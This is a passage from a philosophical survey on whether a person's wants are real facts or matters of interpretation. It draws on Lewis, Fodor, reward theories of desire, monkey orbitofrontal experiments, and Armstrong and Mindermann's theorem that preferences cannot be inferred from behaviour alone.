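Lewis's followers can reply that rationality restricts what Karl may want. Pautz says that pain gives him a reason to want it to stop, Williams says that he should want what is moral, and Lewis ruled out a craving for mud. Buchanan and Dogramaci answer that none of this concerns emeralds, and that a taste for green or blue stones is arbitrary. They are right about the stones, but the rival interpretation of the bet also requires Karl to value money differently depending on a stone's colour, and this looks like the sort of gerrymandered desire that Lewis presumed people don't have.

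Lewis's later theory offers another way to tell the Karls apart. Even if they are disposed to act alike, they could be in different inner states that have different effects in most people. Buchanan and Dogramaci's argument assumes that only evidence and dispositions count. If those inner states had the same causes and effects in everyone, though, Lewis would have no further way to tell the Karls apart.

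Now suppose that Karl's evidence justifies only one set of beliefs. The interpreter attributes those beliefs to him, along with whatever desires would make his behavior sensible. This makes Karl perfectly rational, which is implausible because nobody is. The result is just as implausible for Ines. Her evidence shows that smoking will probably harm her, so the interpreter attributes that belief to her. Since she smokes anyway, the interpreter concludes that she wants the cigarette more than she wants to avoid the harm. The interpreter will never conclude that she is weak-willed, because that would make her less rational.

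To avoid this result, Lewis's followers need desires that are irrational whatever a person believes or does. Morality and pain aside, Buchanan and Dogramaci doubt that there are any such desires, and think there are at most very few. If wanting a saucer of mud is one of only a few, people will still count as almost perfectly rational. Williams takes no position on whether wanting mud is irrational.

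Elliott replies that Lewis never told interpreters to make people as rational as possible. Lewis thought folk psychology expects people to be only near enough rational, and he warned against making them out to be more rational than they are. By this standard, Ines can be weak-willed, because everyone knows that people give in to cravings. This is a good answer to the charge that Karl comes out perfect, but it helps less with the two Karls, because a looser standard will leave more interpretations tied and Lewis never said exactly how rational is near enough.

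Buchanan and Dogramaci conclude that people's attitudes are only contingently connected to rationality. They still expect physical or functional facts to determine what Karl wants, but think we would have to discover which facts these are. Their position suits a realist, because Karl could have particular desires even if different desires would make him look far more reasonable.

### Deriving desires from preferences

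Hattiangadi and Stefánsson present a trilemma for interpreters who want to use decision theory to derive people's beliefs and desires from their preferences. They argue that every existing theorem for doing this has at least one of three faults:

- It leaves several incompatible interpretations standing, as Jeffrey's theory did with Ines's three possible years.
- It demands more orderly preferences than real people have.
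- It relies on preferences that nobody could discover from the physical facts alone.

Demanding more order is especially awkward for anyone who uses decision theory to define desire, because people who fell short would not just be irrational but have no desires at all. Theories designed to describe how people really choose don't solve the problem either. For example, Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory assumes that people simplify a decision before they make it. An interpreter would need to know how Karl had simplified his decision, and could hardly find out without asking him.

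Elliott answers that Lewis never needed such a theorem. Lewis's interpreter also considers Karl's evidence and which desires are reasonable, so Karl's preferences don't have to determine the interpretation by themselves. Elliott also doubts that an interpreter could infer those preferences from his choices. Suppose Karl is cycling towards another cyclist who is on the wrong side of the path. He would most like to change lanes, then to carry on and let the other cyclist go round him, and least of all to stop. To check how he ranks carrying on and stopping, an economist might ask what he would do if he couldn't change lanes. But if Karl discovered that he couldn't, he might suspect that the other cyclist couldn't either, and stop, even though he now prefers carrying on to stopping.

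So the trilemma doesn't refute Lewis, but without a theorem he has no proof that his principles would leave only one interpretation of Karl. Elliott accepts that Lewis only sketched the principles of fit and said even less about the principles of humanity.

### Base facts and standards compared

These theories differ in which facts an interpretation must fit and in what makes one interpretation better than another.

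| Theory | Base facts | Standard of interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Dennett | What the person does and would do | Predicts the person best |
| Davidson | Which sentences the person would rather have true, and what changes her confidence in them | Makes her largely reasonable |
| Lewis in 1974 | The physical facts, as a record of the person's evidence and behaviour | Best balance of rationalisation and charity |
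| Lewis from 1983 | Inner states, with their typical causes and effects in people generally | Near-enough rationality and intelligible human values |
| Williams in 2020 | Perceptions, dispositions to act, and the inner states between them | Makes the person most rational, including in response to good reasons |
| Williams in 2023 | The same, plus how pleasant or unpleasant the person's beliefs feel | The same, but with structural rationality first |
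| Pautz | Conscious experience, dispositions to act, and use of a public language | Makes the person most rational |

Suppose Ines had a twin in matching surroundings who did, said and felt exactly what she does, and would do so in any circumstances. Dennett and Pautz would say the twins want the same things. Lewis and Williams allow that the twins could want different things if their brains work differently enough.

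Interpretations can tie under any of these standards. Lewis offered two ways to describe a person when the best interpretations conflict. The cautious way credits her only with what they all agree on. If the interpretations given by Ines's mother and her tobacconist tied, Ines would have no ranking of smoking and stopping. The more daring way credits her with everything that any of them assigns. She would then rank stopping above smoking and smoking above stopping, which breaks the rule that strict preference runs in only one direction. Williams mentions another possibility, on which Ines has a desire if all the best interpretations include it, lacks it if none do, and neither definitely has it nor definitely lacks it if only some do. Applied to rankings, this would make it indeterminate whether she ranks stopping above smoking, whereas on Lewis's cautious description she has no ranking of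 the two.

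## Are a person's wants states of the brain that science could find?

If the interpretations that Ines's mother and her tobacconist give fit everything she does equally well, a realist will want to look in her brain, which may contain a want that only one of them describes correctly. Lewis identified desires with inner states, but he thought a standard of interpretation helped to determine what each state was a desire for. Other realists have tried to find wants in the brain without such a standard.

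### Desires as sentences in the brain

Jerry Fodor held that people think in an inner language, which philosophers call Mentalese. On his view, to want something is to have a Mentalese sentence in the brain that works as a desire. Philosophers often say that such a sentence is in the "desire box", which stands for what the brain does with the sentence, not for a place. If "I stop smoking" is in Ines's desire box, it will lead her to take steps towards stopping, whereas if it is in her belief box, it will lead her to expect that she will stop.

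Klempner (1997), in *A Defense of Intentional Realism*, compares this to the way a book contains sentences. Someone who knows English can point to the line that means the Russians are coming. Similarly, if Fodor is right, someone with a good enough scanner and enough knowledge of psychology could point to part of Ines's brain and identify it as her desire to stop.

Fodor's theory explains how wants can cause actions. Suppose Ines wants a cigarette and also wants to avoid her manager, and she goes outside. Either desire would give her a reason to go, but she may have gone for only one of them. Davidson thought that her actual reason must be the one that caused her to go. It is easier to see how a sentence stored in brain tissue could cause her to go than how a pattern spread across her whole life could. Fodor wrote that it would be "the end of the world" if his wanting something wasn't literally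 a cause of his reaching for it.

He also argued from what he called systematicity. Anyone who can want John to love Mary can also want Mary to love John. This would be a strange coincidence if the two desires had no parts in common, but it is what we should expect if the brain builds both from the same inner words.

These arguments don't show that every want has its own sentence in the brain. Dennett discusses a programmer who remarked that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was true and useful to the program's opponents, but the tendency came from many instructions working together, none of which mentioned getting the queen out early. Ines might likewise want her friends' approval without anything in her brain that means "my friends approve of me". Klempner agrees with Dennett that beliefs and desires are complicated dispositions to behave, but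 still thinks they cause actions. So someone can be a realist about wants without believing in Mentalese.

Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023), in *The best game in town*, argue that the evidence for a language of thought has grown stronger since Fodor proposed it in 1975. They list six properties that make a form of representation like a language:

- It has separate parts. You can delete "pink" from "pink square" and leave "square", but you can't remove the colour from a picture of a pink square without altering the picture of the square.
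- Its parts keep their identity when they change roles, as "John" does in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John".
- It can apply a predicate to a subject, as in "Mary is tall".
- It has logical words such as "not" and "or".
- The mind can use it in reasoning automatically, without help from a spoken language.
- It can represent something abstract, such as a bottle of no particular shape or colour.

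Quilty-Dunn and his co-authors report that these properties tend to occur together in adult perception, in the reasoning of infants and animals, and in quick, intuitive judgements. They accept that the mind also uses images, maps and other formats. In *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, Lupyan (2023) replies that human thinking fits the predicted properties poorly. In *The computational and the representational language of thought hypotheses*, Chalmers accepts that thoughts have structure but rejects Fodor's further claim that thinking consists in computing with symbols.

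This evidence is about the format of thought, so it supports Fodor's view of desire only indirectly. If Ines can combine inner words to form the belief that she will stop smoking, she can presumably combine the same words to form the desire to stop. But a scan that found "I smoke" and "I stop" in her desire box would show only that she wants both. To learn which she prefers, we would also have to find something in her brain that gives one sentence more weight than the other.

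### Dispositions and natural kinds

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that to believe something is to have enough of the dispositions that people associate with believing it, including dispositions to feel and think in certain ways as well as to act. No single disposition is essential. He thinks it is a mistake to look for a belief in one part of the brain, and he treats other attitudes, including desire, the same way.

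The account suits desire well because desires have many familiar signs. Nora has nearly all the dispositions that go with wanting tea, so she wants tea. Ines has about half of those that go with wanting to stop smoking, so Schwitzgebel would call hers an in-between case. He would say that once we have described what she tends to do, feel and think, we shouldn't expect a further fact about whether she *really* wants to stop. He can still be a realist about her dispositions. But people decide which dispositions belong on the list and how many are enough, and an interpretivist will recognise that decision as a standard of interpretation.

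Krzysztof Poslajko argues that beliefs exist but are not fully real. He accepts that statements about people's beliefs can be true, but denies that belief is a natural kind, a category that exists in nature independently of how we sort things. On this view, beliefs are like weeds. Gardens contain weeds, and a gardener can be wrong about how many, but botanists don't use the category to classify plants.

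Poslajko's argument doesn't automatically extend to desire, because science might find a natural kind that matches desire even if it finds none that matches belief. Some philosophers think science has already found one for desire.

### Desire as part of the brain's reward system

Timothy Schroeder argued, later with Nomy Arpaly, that desires are states of the brain system that learns from rewards. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, calls the method behind this theory natural kindism. Philosophers who use it start from what people already associate with desire, chiefly that desires cause actions, and look for whatever in the brain causes actions. If the same kind of system does this in everyone, then desires are states of that system, just as water turned out to be H₂O.

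The reward system keeps track of how much reward someone is receiving and how much she expected. Learning depends on the difference:

learning signal = reward received − reward expected

Suppose Nora tries a new tea, and her brain expects a reward of 3 but receives 5. The signal is the difference, +2, so her brain raises the value it stores for that tea, and she becomes more likely to make it again. If the reward had been 1, the signal would have been −2 and the stored value would have fallen. In this technical sense, a reward is whatever triggers this kind of learning.

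According to Arpaly and Schroeder, Nora wants tea for its own sake if her brain treats tea as a reward. She can therefore want tea without thinking about it, even while she is asleep. Pober compares a desire to a light bulb connected to a switch, because the connection exists even when nobody is pressing the switch.

The theory explains why a disposition to act may not be enough for a desire. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he comes across. He gets no pleasure from it and can't say why. If desires were only dispositions to act, he would want the radios to be on. Arpaly and Schroeder can deny this, because turning them on doesn't reward him. But if his reward system did respond to radios and nothing else about him changed, it would still be doubtful whether he wanted them on.

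The theory has other surprising consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, on this theory, a creature that could never move or feel could still have desires if it could represent things and learn from rewards in the right way. A defender can answer that discoveries about natural kinds are often surprising. For example, nobody could have worked out what water is made of from the meaning of the word "water".

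The argument also has a gap. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Three Faces of Desire* explains that Schroeder has to treat the technical and ordinary senses of "reward" as the same. Scientists have discovered what rewards are in the technical sense, in which they are things that drive learning. In the ordinary sense, to reward people is to give them something they want. The science of reward shows what wanting is only if both senses pick out the same thing. A drug could teach someone's brain to seek it even though she had never wanted it, and it would then be a reward only in the technical sense.

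Even if the theory is correct, it might not help much with Ines. Arpaly and Schroeder apply it to things that people want for their own sake. If Ines wants to stop smoking only to stay healthy, they would explain this by her desire for health and her beliefs about cigarettes, so we shouldn't expect to find a separate state of her reward system that is her desire to stop.

### Neurons that track the value of juice

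Neuroscientists have looked for preferences mainly in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded single neurons there while monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts. They inferred how much each juice was worth to a monkey from its choices. Padoa-Schioppa (2010), in *Choices, Values and Neurons*, shows a set of choices in which one unit of the better-liked juice was worth as much as 4.1 units of the other. If value rises in proportion to amount, a monkey with these preferences will usually choose one unit of the better-liked juice when the alternative is three units of the other, but will usually choose the other when offered six.

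*Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) describes three kinds of neuron found in the experiment. Some fired according to the value of one of the juices on offer, some according to the value of the juice the monkey chose, and some according to which juice it chose. Their activity didn't depend on whether a juice appeared on the left or the right, or on which way the monkey had to move its eyes, so they seemed to respond to the juices themselves.

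In a later experiment, the neurons for apple juice responded in the same way whether the alternative was grape juice or water. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai think this may explain why preferences are rarely circular. If each juice has the same value whatever the alternative, a monkey that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. People with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex made circular choices between foods more often than healthy people did.

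Brain scans suggest that humans have similar signals. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, a review that questions whether the brain has a common currency of value, reports that activity in this part of the brain varies with the value of money, smells, tastes, faces and natural scenes. In one study, it tracked how much people would pay to look at an attractive face.

These results show that brain activity correlates with choices, but not that it causes them. In *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices*, Ballesta, Shi and colleagues tested whether it does by passing electric currents through the orbitofrontal cortex of three monkeys. They first showed two of the monkeys one juice offer after another and used a strong current of at least 100 microamps. In 29 sessions, a current during the first offer made the monkeys favour the second. In another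 25, a current during the second offer made them favour the first and choose more erratically. The current seemed to stop the monkeys from properly valuing the offer on the screen.

The next experiment used a weaker current of 50 microamps to raise values instead of disrupting them. Neurons for different juices are mixed together, so no electrode can stimulate the neurons for only one juice. Ballesta and colleagues got round this by using the way the neurons adapt to the range of values on offer. Suppose one neuron's firing rises from 0 to 20 spikes a second as the value of juice A goes from 0 to 6, and another's rises by the same amount as the value of juice B goes from 0 to 10. A current that adds one spike a second to both is like adding 0.3 to the value of A and 0.5 to the value of B. A monkey that had valued both offers at 4 would now value A at 4.3 and B at 4.5, so it should choose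 B.

Ballesta and colleagues tested this prediction in 97 sessions with two monkeys. In both animals, the current shifted choices towards the juice with the wider range of values, and the shift was larger when the ranges differed more. Neither the type of juice nor the position of the electrode explained the results, since in some pairs of sessions only the amounts on offer changed. The monkeys also chose faster under the current, as they normally do when the chosen offer is worth more to them. These results are strong evidence that the neurons help to cause the choices. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* adds that weak stimulation can disrupt the comparison of two offers without altering their values.

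Results from rodent experiments are less consistent. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, switched off the middle part of the orbitofrontal cortex in rats and found no effect on how they chose between foods. They had earlier found the same for the outer part. But *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* reports that switching off the outer part in mice badly disrupted choices between juices. Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, found that rats needed both the orbitofrontal cortex and the striatum, a structure deeper in the brain, to make economic decisions. Differences in species and tasks may explain some of the conflict.

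The evidence falls well short of Padoa-Schioppa's claim to WashU Medicine that the same circuit is responsible for every choice that depends on subjective preferences, and probably helps people decide whom to marry. Monkeys with damage to the central part of the orbitofrontal cortex keep their basic food preferences, although they no longer adjust their choices properly after eating their fill of one food. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, argue that animals don't need the area for simple choices between things whose value they have experienced. They think it represents how a task or environment works, so that the animal can predict what will happen. If so, a monkey's settled liking for grape juice may be stored elsewhere.

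### Can a brain choose without values?

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that the brain may not normally use values to choose. They use "value" to mean a number on a single scale that measures how much any good is worth to someone, whatever the alternatives. They accept that the brain may be able to calculate such numbers when it has to. But someone choosing between an orange and a car doesn't need to, since she will know at once whether she is thirsty or has somewhere to go.

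People could choose in other ways. Someone looking for a flat could take the cheapest and consider other features only if two flats cost the same. Rules of this kind can produce the choices that Savage first made in Allais's lottery problem and later corrected. A brain could also learn what to do without learning what anything is worth. Suppose four actions bring an animal 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A common learning method increases the animal's tendency to repeat any action that turns out better than expected. The animal may end up with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It will then always choose the third action, which is as good a choice as any, but you couldn't tell from those numbers that the fourth action is just as good or that the second is better than the first.

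Hayden and Niv describe an experiment in which people seem to have learned in this way. Participants learned which of two options won more often, and which of two others lost less often. When they then had to choose between the worse of the winning options and the better of the losing ones, they tended to choose the losing option, even though the other was plainly worth more. Apparently, they had learned to pick one option and avoid the other in each pair, and carried these habits into the new choice.

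If the brain doesn't calculate values, we still have to explain why neurons seem to track them. Hayden and Niv point out that anything that affects choices, including attention, excitement and the vigour of a movement, will tend to vary with value. They compare the brain to a swarm of bees looking for a home. Possible sites differ in about 20 ways that matter, but each scout checks only three or four, and badly. The scouts advertise the sites they like, and sites compete for supporters until one wins. The swarm's activity correlates with a site's quality, although no bee has worked out what the site is worth.

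Another possibility is that the neurons represent which juice is on offer, not how good it is. With only a few juices, some neurons would fire most for the best one by chance. But *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025), a review of theories about this part of the brain, mentions neurons that responded to a smell associated with a certain juice and responded less once the animal had drunk its fill of that juice. The juice hadn't changed, but the animal presumably wanted it less. The weaker response is hard to explain if those neurons represented only the juice's identity.

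Researchers also disagree about whether some neurons track how much each option is worth or which option the animal prefers. In a 1999 experiment, neurons fired little for an option when the alternative was better and more when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv think this looks like a record of preference, not of worth. Ten years earlier, Padoa-Schioppa and Cai had suggested that the neurons adapt to the range of values on offer, so the same option can produce different firing when the range changes. The second stimulation experiment supports their explanation, since Ballesta and colleagues used this adaptation to predict which way the monkeys' choices would shift.

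Hayden and Niv's deepest objection is that we can measure value only through choices. If the neurons' activity always matches the choices, it may simply record preferences. If it sometimes doesn't, we can't tell whether it still tracks value, because we have nothing else to check it against. Shi (2021), in *Causal Function and Bias Correlation of the Orbitofrontal Cortex in Economic Choices*, admits that the usual definition of value is circular, but suggests that neurons could provide an independent measure of it.

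Shi's own experiments show how this might work. Monkeys chose between the same juices, which were offered together on some trials and one after the other on others. When the offers came in sequence, the monkeys were more likely to choose the juice they generally preferred. The neurons that tracked value didn't show this extra preference, which seemed to arise late in the trial, after the monkey had compared the offers. This suggests that a choice doesn't always match the valuation that preceded it, though the evidence isn't fully independent of choices, because Shi used choices to identify the value neurons in the first place.

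Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If neurons encode value on a single scale, they should respond the same way to two offers of 0.05 millilitres of juice together as to one offer of 0.10 millilitres, even if the animal has never seen the combination. Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had tried this when they wrote.

If the neurons fail the test, economists who hoped to measure value in the brain will be disappointed, but a realist about preferences may not be. A monkey that has learned to take grape juice over tea without calculating what either is worth may still have a preference for grape juice, and an observer could be wrong about it. But the realist would have to accept that people, like the animal that always chose the third action, might have far fewer rankings in their heads than their choices suggest.

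### Wanting without liking

Experiments by the neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson contradicted the long-held assumption that dopamine, a chemical that carries signals in the reward system, produces pleasure. According to Scientific American's *Dopamine*, their animals ate sweets far more voraciously than normal under the influence of dopamine, but didn't seem to enjoy them more and sometimes seemed to enjoy them less. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that rats without a working reward system can still take pleasure in tastes. Similarly, people with Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine neurons, can still enjoy life but often have trouble getting motivated.

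Berridge and Robinson concluded that the brain has separate systems for "wanting" and "liking". They use quotation marks because they mean brain processes, not the ordinary attitudes. "Wanting" is a pull that people can feel even towards things they neither expect to enjoy nor think good. Berridge and Robinson found it especially strong in addiction.

Philosophers who identify desire with a part of the reward system have to decide which part. Carolyn Morillo argued that the release of dopamine is itself pleasure and that desires are therefore episodes of pleasure. Schroeder answered that dopamine drives learning and that pleasure is one of its effects. Berridge's experiments support Schroeder on this point, but they don't settle whether desire is the pull, the pleasure or the learning.

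Arpaly and Schroeder think that what people want is what their brains treat as a reward when they get it. Pober thinks it is what their brains expect to be rewarding. The two usually match, because the brain corrects its expectations when they are wrong. But in Pober's example, Marge has never tasted frog legs and finds the thought of them disgusting. She tries them to please her host and loves them. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, she seems to have wanted frog legs all along. On Pober's, she starts to want them only once her brain has learned to expect them to be rewarding.

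In addiction, the two can stay apart for years. Pober interprets Berridge and Robinson's findings to mean that addicts' brains keep predicting more reward from the drug than it brings. (Berridge himself doesn't think these parts of the brain calculate expected and received reward.) Suppose that Ines's brain works this way:

| | Reward her brain expects | Reward her brain receives |
|---|---|---|
| A cigarette | 9 | 4 |
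| Nicotine gum | 5 | 6 |

She reaches for the cigarette because her brain expects more from it. Pober holds that she wants the cigarette more, while Arpaly and Schroeder hold that she wants the gum more and smokes because of a faulty prediction. Arpaly and Schroeder conclude that addiction can make people less responsible for their actions, because those actions don't come from their desires. Pober thinks this conclusion depends on identifying desire with the wrong part of the system.

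Pober, Arpaly and Schroeder could agree about every number in the table and about which of them causes Ines to smoke. They would still disagree about what she wants. (Whether even a complete account of her brain could settle such a question is a further matter.)

### From a signal to a want

Recordings of neurons are evidence that a quantity in the brain predicts what someone chooses, and stimulation experiments are evidence that it causes the choice. Neither is enough to show that the quantity is what the person wants.

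Many things cause choices without being wants. The position of the cake in the cafeteria causes Joe to take it, but that position isn't one of his desires. Nervousness can make a tennis player double fault. When Ballesta and colleagues passed a current through a monkey's brain, they may have made it want juice B more, or they may have pushed it towards B without changing how much it wanted either juice. The monkeys' faster responses fit the first description, but a push could also make them faster. Neuroscientists have no reason to choose between the descriptions unless they already have some idea what else a desire should do. Presumably it should also affect what the monkey enjoys, looks for and works to get.

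The same problem arises when scientists find several kinds of value in one brain. *Economic and social values in the brain*, a 2023 review of studies of brain damage in humans, distinguishes the value people experience when they receive something, the value they anticipate when they are learning, and the value that guides their decisions. A scientist who says that only decision value is the preference is applying the economists' idea that choices reveal preferences, while one who chooses experienced value is assuming that people want whatever pleases them. Either may be right, but both are relying on an idea that didn't come from the brain data.

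A realist's best argument for the third claim is that one state explains all the usual signs of desire. Chemists identified water with H₂O because that explained why water boils, freezes and dissolves salt as it does, not merely because H₂O was present wherever there was water. If one state of Nora's brain explained why she makes tea, enjoys the thought of it, misses it when there is none and notices the kettle, it would be perverse to insist that her desire for tea might be something else.

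### What discoveries would help to settle it?

Realists could test their view on the gamblers who chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. Neuroscientists could record how strongly the brain values each bet while people choose and again while they name prices. If the signals favoured the safe bet both times, and the long shot came out higher only when people turned the value into a price, this would be good evidence that they had preferred the safe bet and mispriced the bets. Shi found something similar in monkeys, whose values stayed the same while a later stage altered their choices. If the signals instead favoured the safe bet during choice and the long shot during pricing, people probably had no single ranking of the bets. A realist could accept this as a fact about them, but would have to give up the idea that they had a true preference between the bets.

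Anchoring allows a similar test. If writing down a high social security number changed the price a student offered for a keyboard but not the value her brain assigned to it, the number distorted her report. If it changed both, it may have helped create her preference.

In Ines's case, the most helpful discovery would be a single brain state that explained most of what she does, feels and thinks about stopping. Strengthening it should make her go to her course more often, feel more pleased at the thought of stopping and notice more reasons to stop. Scientists should also be able to use it to predict what she would do in untested situations, including ones where her mother and her tobacconist make the same wrong prediction. The same kind of state should have the same effects in other people.

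If each sign of desire turned out to depend on a different brain system, that would count against the realists who identify wants with states of the brain. One system might pull Ines towards cigarettes, another might produce her enjoyment of them, and a third might lead her to judge that she should stop, with nothing combining the three except what she did next. Desire would then be like jade, which turned out to be two different minerals, and it makes no sense to ask which of them is the real jade. Natural kindists think that scientists should drop a mental category that splits up in this way. The finding would not count against Schwitzgebel's view, since he never expected one state behind all the signs. Ines's urge, enjoyment and judgement would still be facts about her, but none of them would be a fact about how she ranks smoking against stopping.

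## Could complete knowledge of the brain settle what a person wants?

Suppose neuroscientists had a model of every cell in Ines's brain and could calculate what she would do in any situation. Interpretivism alone does not imply that they would be unable to settle what she wants. One might argue that they couldn't, because no scan can show which interpretation of her is best, but that argument needs further assumptions. To identify them, we can start with an observer who can predict everything Ines does but knows nothing about her brain.

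### Any want can fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person with two functions. A reward function, R, gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1, which measures how much the person wants it. A planner, p, turns a reward function into behaviour, and contains all her good sense, biases and weaknesses. What she would do in each situation is her policy, π. A planner and a reward function are compatible with her policy if

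p(R) = π

Each compatible pair splits a person's behaviour into what she wants and how she acts on it. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows her whole policy, so watching her for longer can't help. In Ines's case, the observer would know whether she would take a pill that ended her craving.

Their first theorem is that for every reward function R and every policy π, some planner p makes the two compatible, meaning that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. So Ines might want only to stand on one leg, yet have a planner that never produces that action.

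Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial, and the idea behind it is familiar. If two numbers add up to 7, you can't work out the first without knowing something about the second. The cafeteria director had the same difficulty when she tried to separate Joe's preference from the effect of the counter's layout. But the theorem leaves an observer far more freedom than the example of Bob and Bob\* did, enough to reverse the whole ranking attributed to a person.

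This kind of ignorance could lead someone acting on Ines's behalf to serve her badly. Armstrong and Mindermann measure her loss as regret, the gap between what he achieves for her and the best he could have achieved. They apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever he does, she might have a reward function on which his regret is at least half the maximum possible.

### Five accounts of two purchases

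Suppose that Ines faces only two choices. At eight in the morning she can buy a packet of cigarettes or walk past the shop, and at noon she can pay for the course or close the web page. She buys the packet and pays for the course. Her mother thinks that she wants to stop smoking but that craving takes over before ten. Four other pairs predict the same purchases:

| | Buy the packet | Walk past | Pay for the course | Close the page | Planner |
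|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her mother's account | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | Craving decides before ten; after that, she takes the highest reward |
| No wants | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | She follows her routine, whatever the rewards |
| Wants whatever she does | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | She always takes the highest reward |
| Wants to avoid whatever she does | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | She always takes the lowest reward |
| Her mother's account reversed | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | Craving decides before ten; after that, she takes the lowest reward |

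Armstrong and Mindermann call the three middle accounts degenerate. These accounts work for any policy, because an observer can write them down once he knows what the person does. The account on which Ines wants whatever she does makes her perfectly rational only by redescribing her purchases as wants, which was also the problem with revealed preference.

The last account comes from putting a minus sign in front of both parts of her mother's. Let −p be the planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its opposite. Then

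−p(−R) = p(R) = π

so the reversed pair is compatible whenever the original is. On this account Ines wants to smoke and pays for the course because, after ten, she always does what she wants least.

### Why simplicity does not exclude the rivals

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann prove two results about the complexity of a pair, which they measure by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it (its Kolmogorov complexity).

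The degenerate pairs are almost as simple as the simplest compatible pair. Suppose the shortest program that specifies a compatible pair is a million bits long. A short extra routine can apply that pair's planner to its reward function, which yields the person's policy, π. Another can turn π into a planner that always produces π, and attach a reward of zero to everything. If these routines together take 200 bits, the no-wants account needs at most 1,000,200 bits. Similar routines produce the other two degenerate pairs.

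The second result is that reversing a pair hardly changes its complexity, because it adds only two minus signs. For example, the instruction "take the lowest reward" is as short as "take the highest reward".

Both results assume a reasonable programming language, in which routines like these are short. Someone could invent a language that describes her mother's account with the single symbol 0 and needs enormous programs for its rivals. Even in a reasonable language, a small difference in length may matter a lot, because on a common version of the razor each extra bit halves a theory's probability. A pair that is ten bits shorter is then 1,024 times as likely. But if the difference depends on how the language writes minus signs, it is not evidence about Ines.

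Other measures of simplicity don't help much. The no-wants account takes hardly any longer to run than the policy, so penalizing slow programs wouldn't rule it out. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complicated would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but an observer could then use one degenerate account for half of Ines's situations and another for the rest. The reversed pair would also pass whenever the original did.

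Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any sensible account, such as her mother's, is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. A sensible account has to specify exactly how strong each bias is and explain, for example, why an arbitrary number seems to affect the price of chocolate more than that of wine. It also depends on judgements that vary. Americans and Indians have given systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and people disagree about the rational answer to Allais's lottery problem. These are reasonable grounds for the conjecture, but the main conclusion doesn't depend on it, because even if her mother's account were as simple as the degenerate ones, simplicity wouldn't single it out.

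However, the no-wants account may be simple only because it includes a want without calling it one. Its planner has to reproduce everything Ines does, and the shortest way to do that might be to calculate what would help her to stop smoking and then allow for craving. The planner would then contain her mother's account. So the theorem shows that a short description of behaviour doesn't identify which of its parts is the want, though wants could still be useful for describing behaviour compactly.

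*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the theorem, compares this with physics. No experiment could distinguish general relativity from a theory that invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts, but for prediction it wouldn't matter which we used. With preferences, the choice matters a great deal because people act on them. A comment on the post gives the example of a man who drinks coffee every morning. Perhaps he would rather not, but can't wake up without it. By the same reasoning, perhaps he really wants heroin, since he would seek it out once he had tried it, and his abstinence so far is the mistake.

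### Is there a true decomposition?

Armstrong and Mindermann write as realists would, referring to "the true decomposition" in their abstract and later to "the genuine human reward function". On a realist reading, Ines has one reward function and one planner, but her behaviour isn't enough to identify them, just as the $10 receipt total wasn't enough to identify the number of oranges. An observer also needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. For a realist, these assumptions can be false, so if everyone assumed that people want heroin, everyone would be wrong.

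But Armstrong and Mindermann say they are looking for a "reasonable" pair, which they define as one that agrees with human judgements about rationality. They add that such a pair would contain information about the culture and personality of whoever constructed it. This fits an interpretivist reading, on which the assumptions are a standard of interpretation and no decomposition is correct or incorrect until someone supplies such a standard.

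The proof is neutral between realism and interpretivism, because it uses only the equation p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann present the result as an instance of David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison suits the interpretivist better, because a realist will say that what Ines wants is itself part of what is, and that one fact often can't be deduced from another.

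People agree fairly often about what others want and when they are being irrational. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn by observation. A realist can add that we share them because we have similar brains and our ancestors did better when they guessed right. This explanation is plausible for hunger and fear, but natural selection is less likely to have made us good at telling a craving for cigarettes from a considered liking for them.

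### Reading the program in the head

In the theorem, the observer has no access to what goes on inside Ines, so a realist will say that he should look there. Armstrong has distinguished three levels of access to a system. With a black box, the observer knows only which inputs lead to which outputs. With a white box, he also knows the algorithm, the steps that connect them. With a structured white box, he knows which parts of the algorithm are beliefs, which are preferences, and which select actions. A complete neuroscience would make Ines a white box, but it's less clear that it would make her a structured one.

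Armstrong and Mindermann give an example of how much an algorithm can reveal. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, three kings and two tens. Only four tens would beat her, but Bob has been betting confidently. She matches his bet. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that she will probably lose. Her bet fits both reward functions, even though they are exact opposites.

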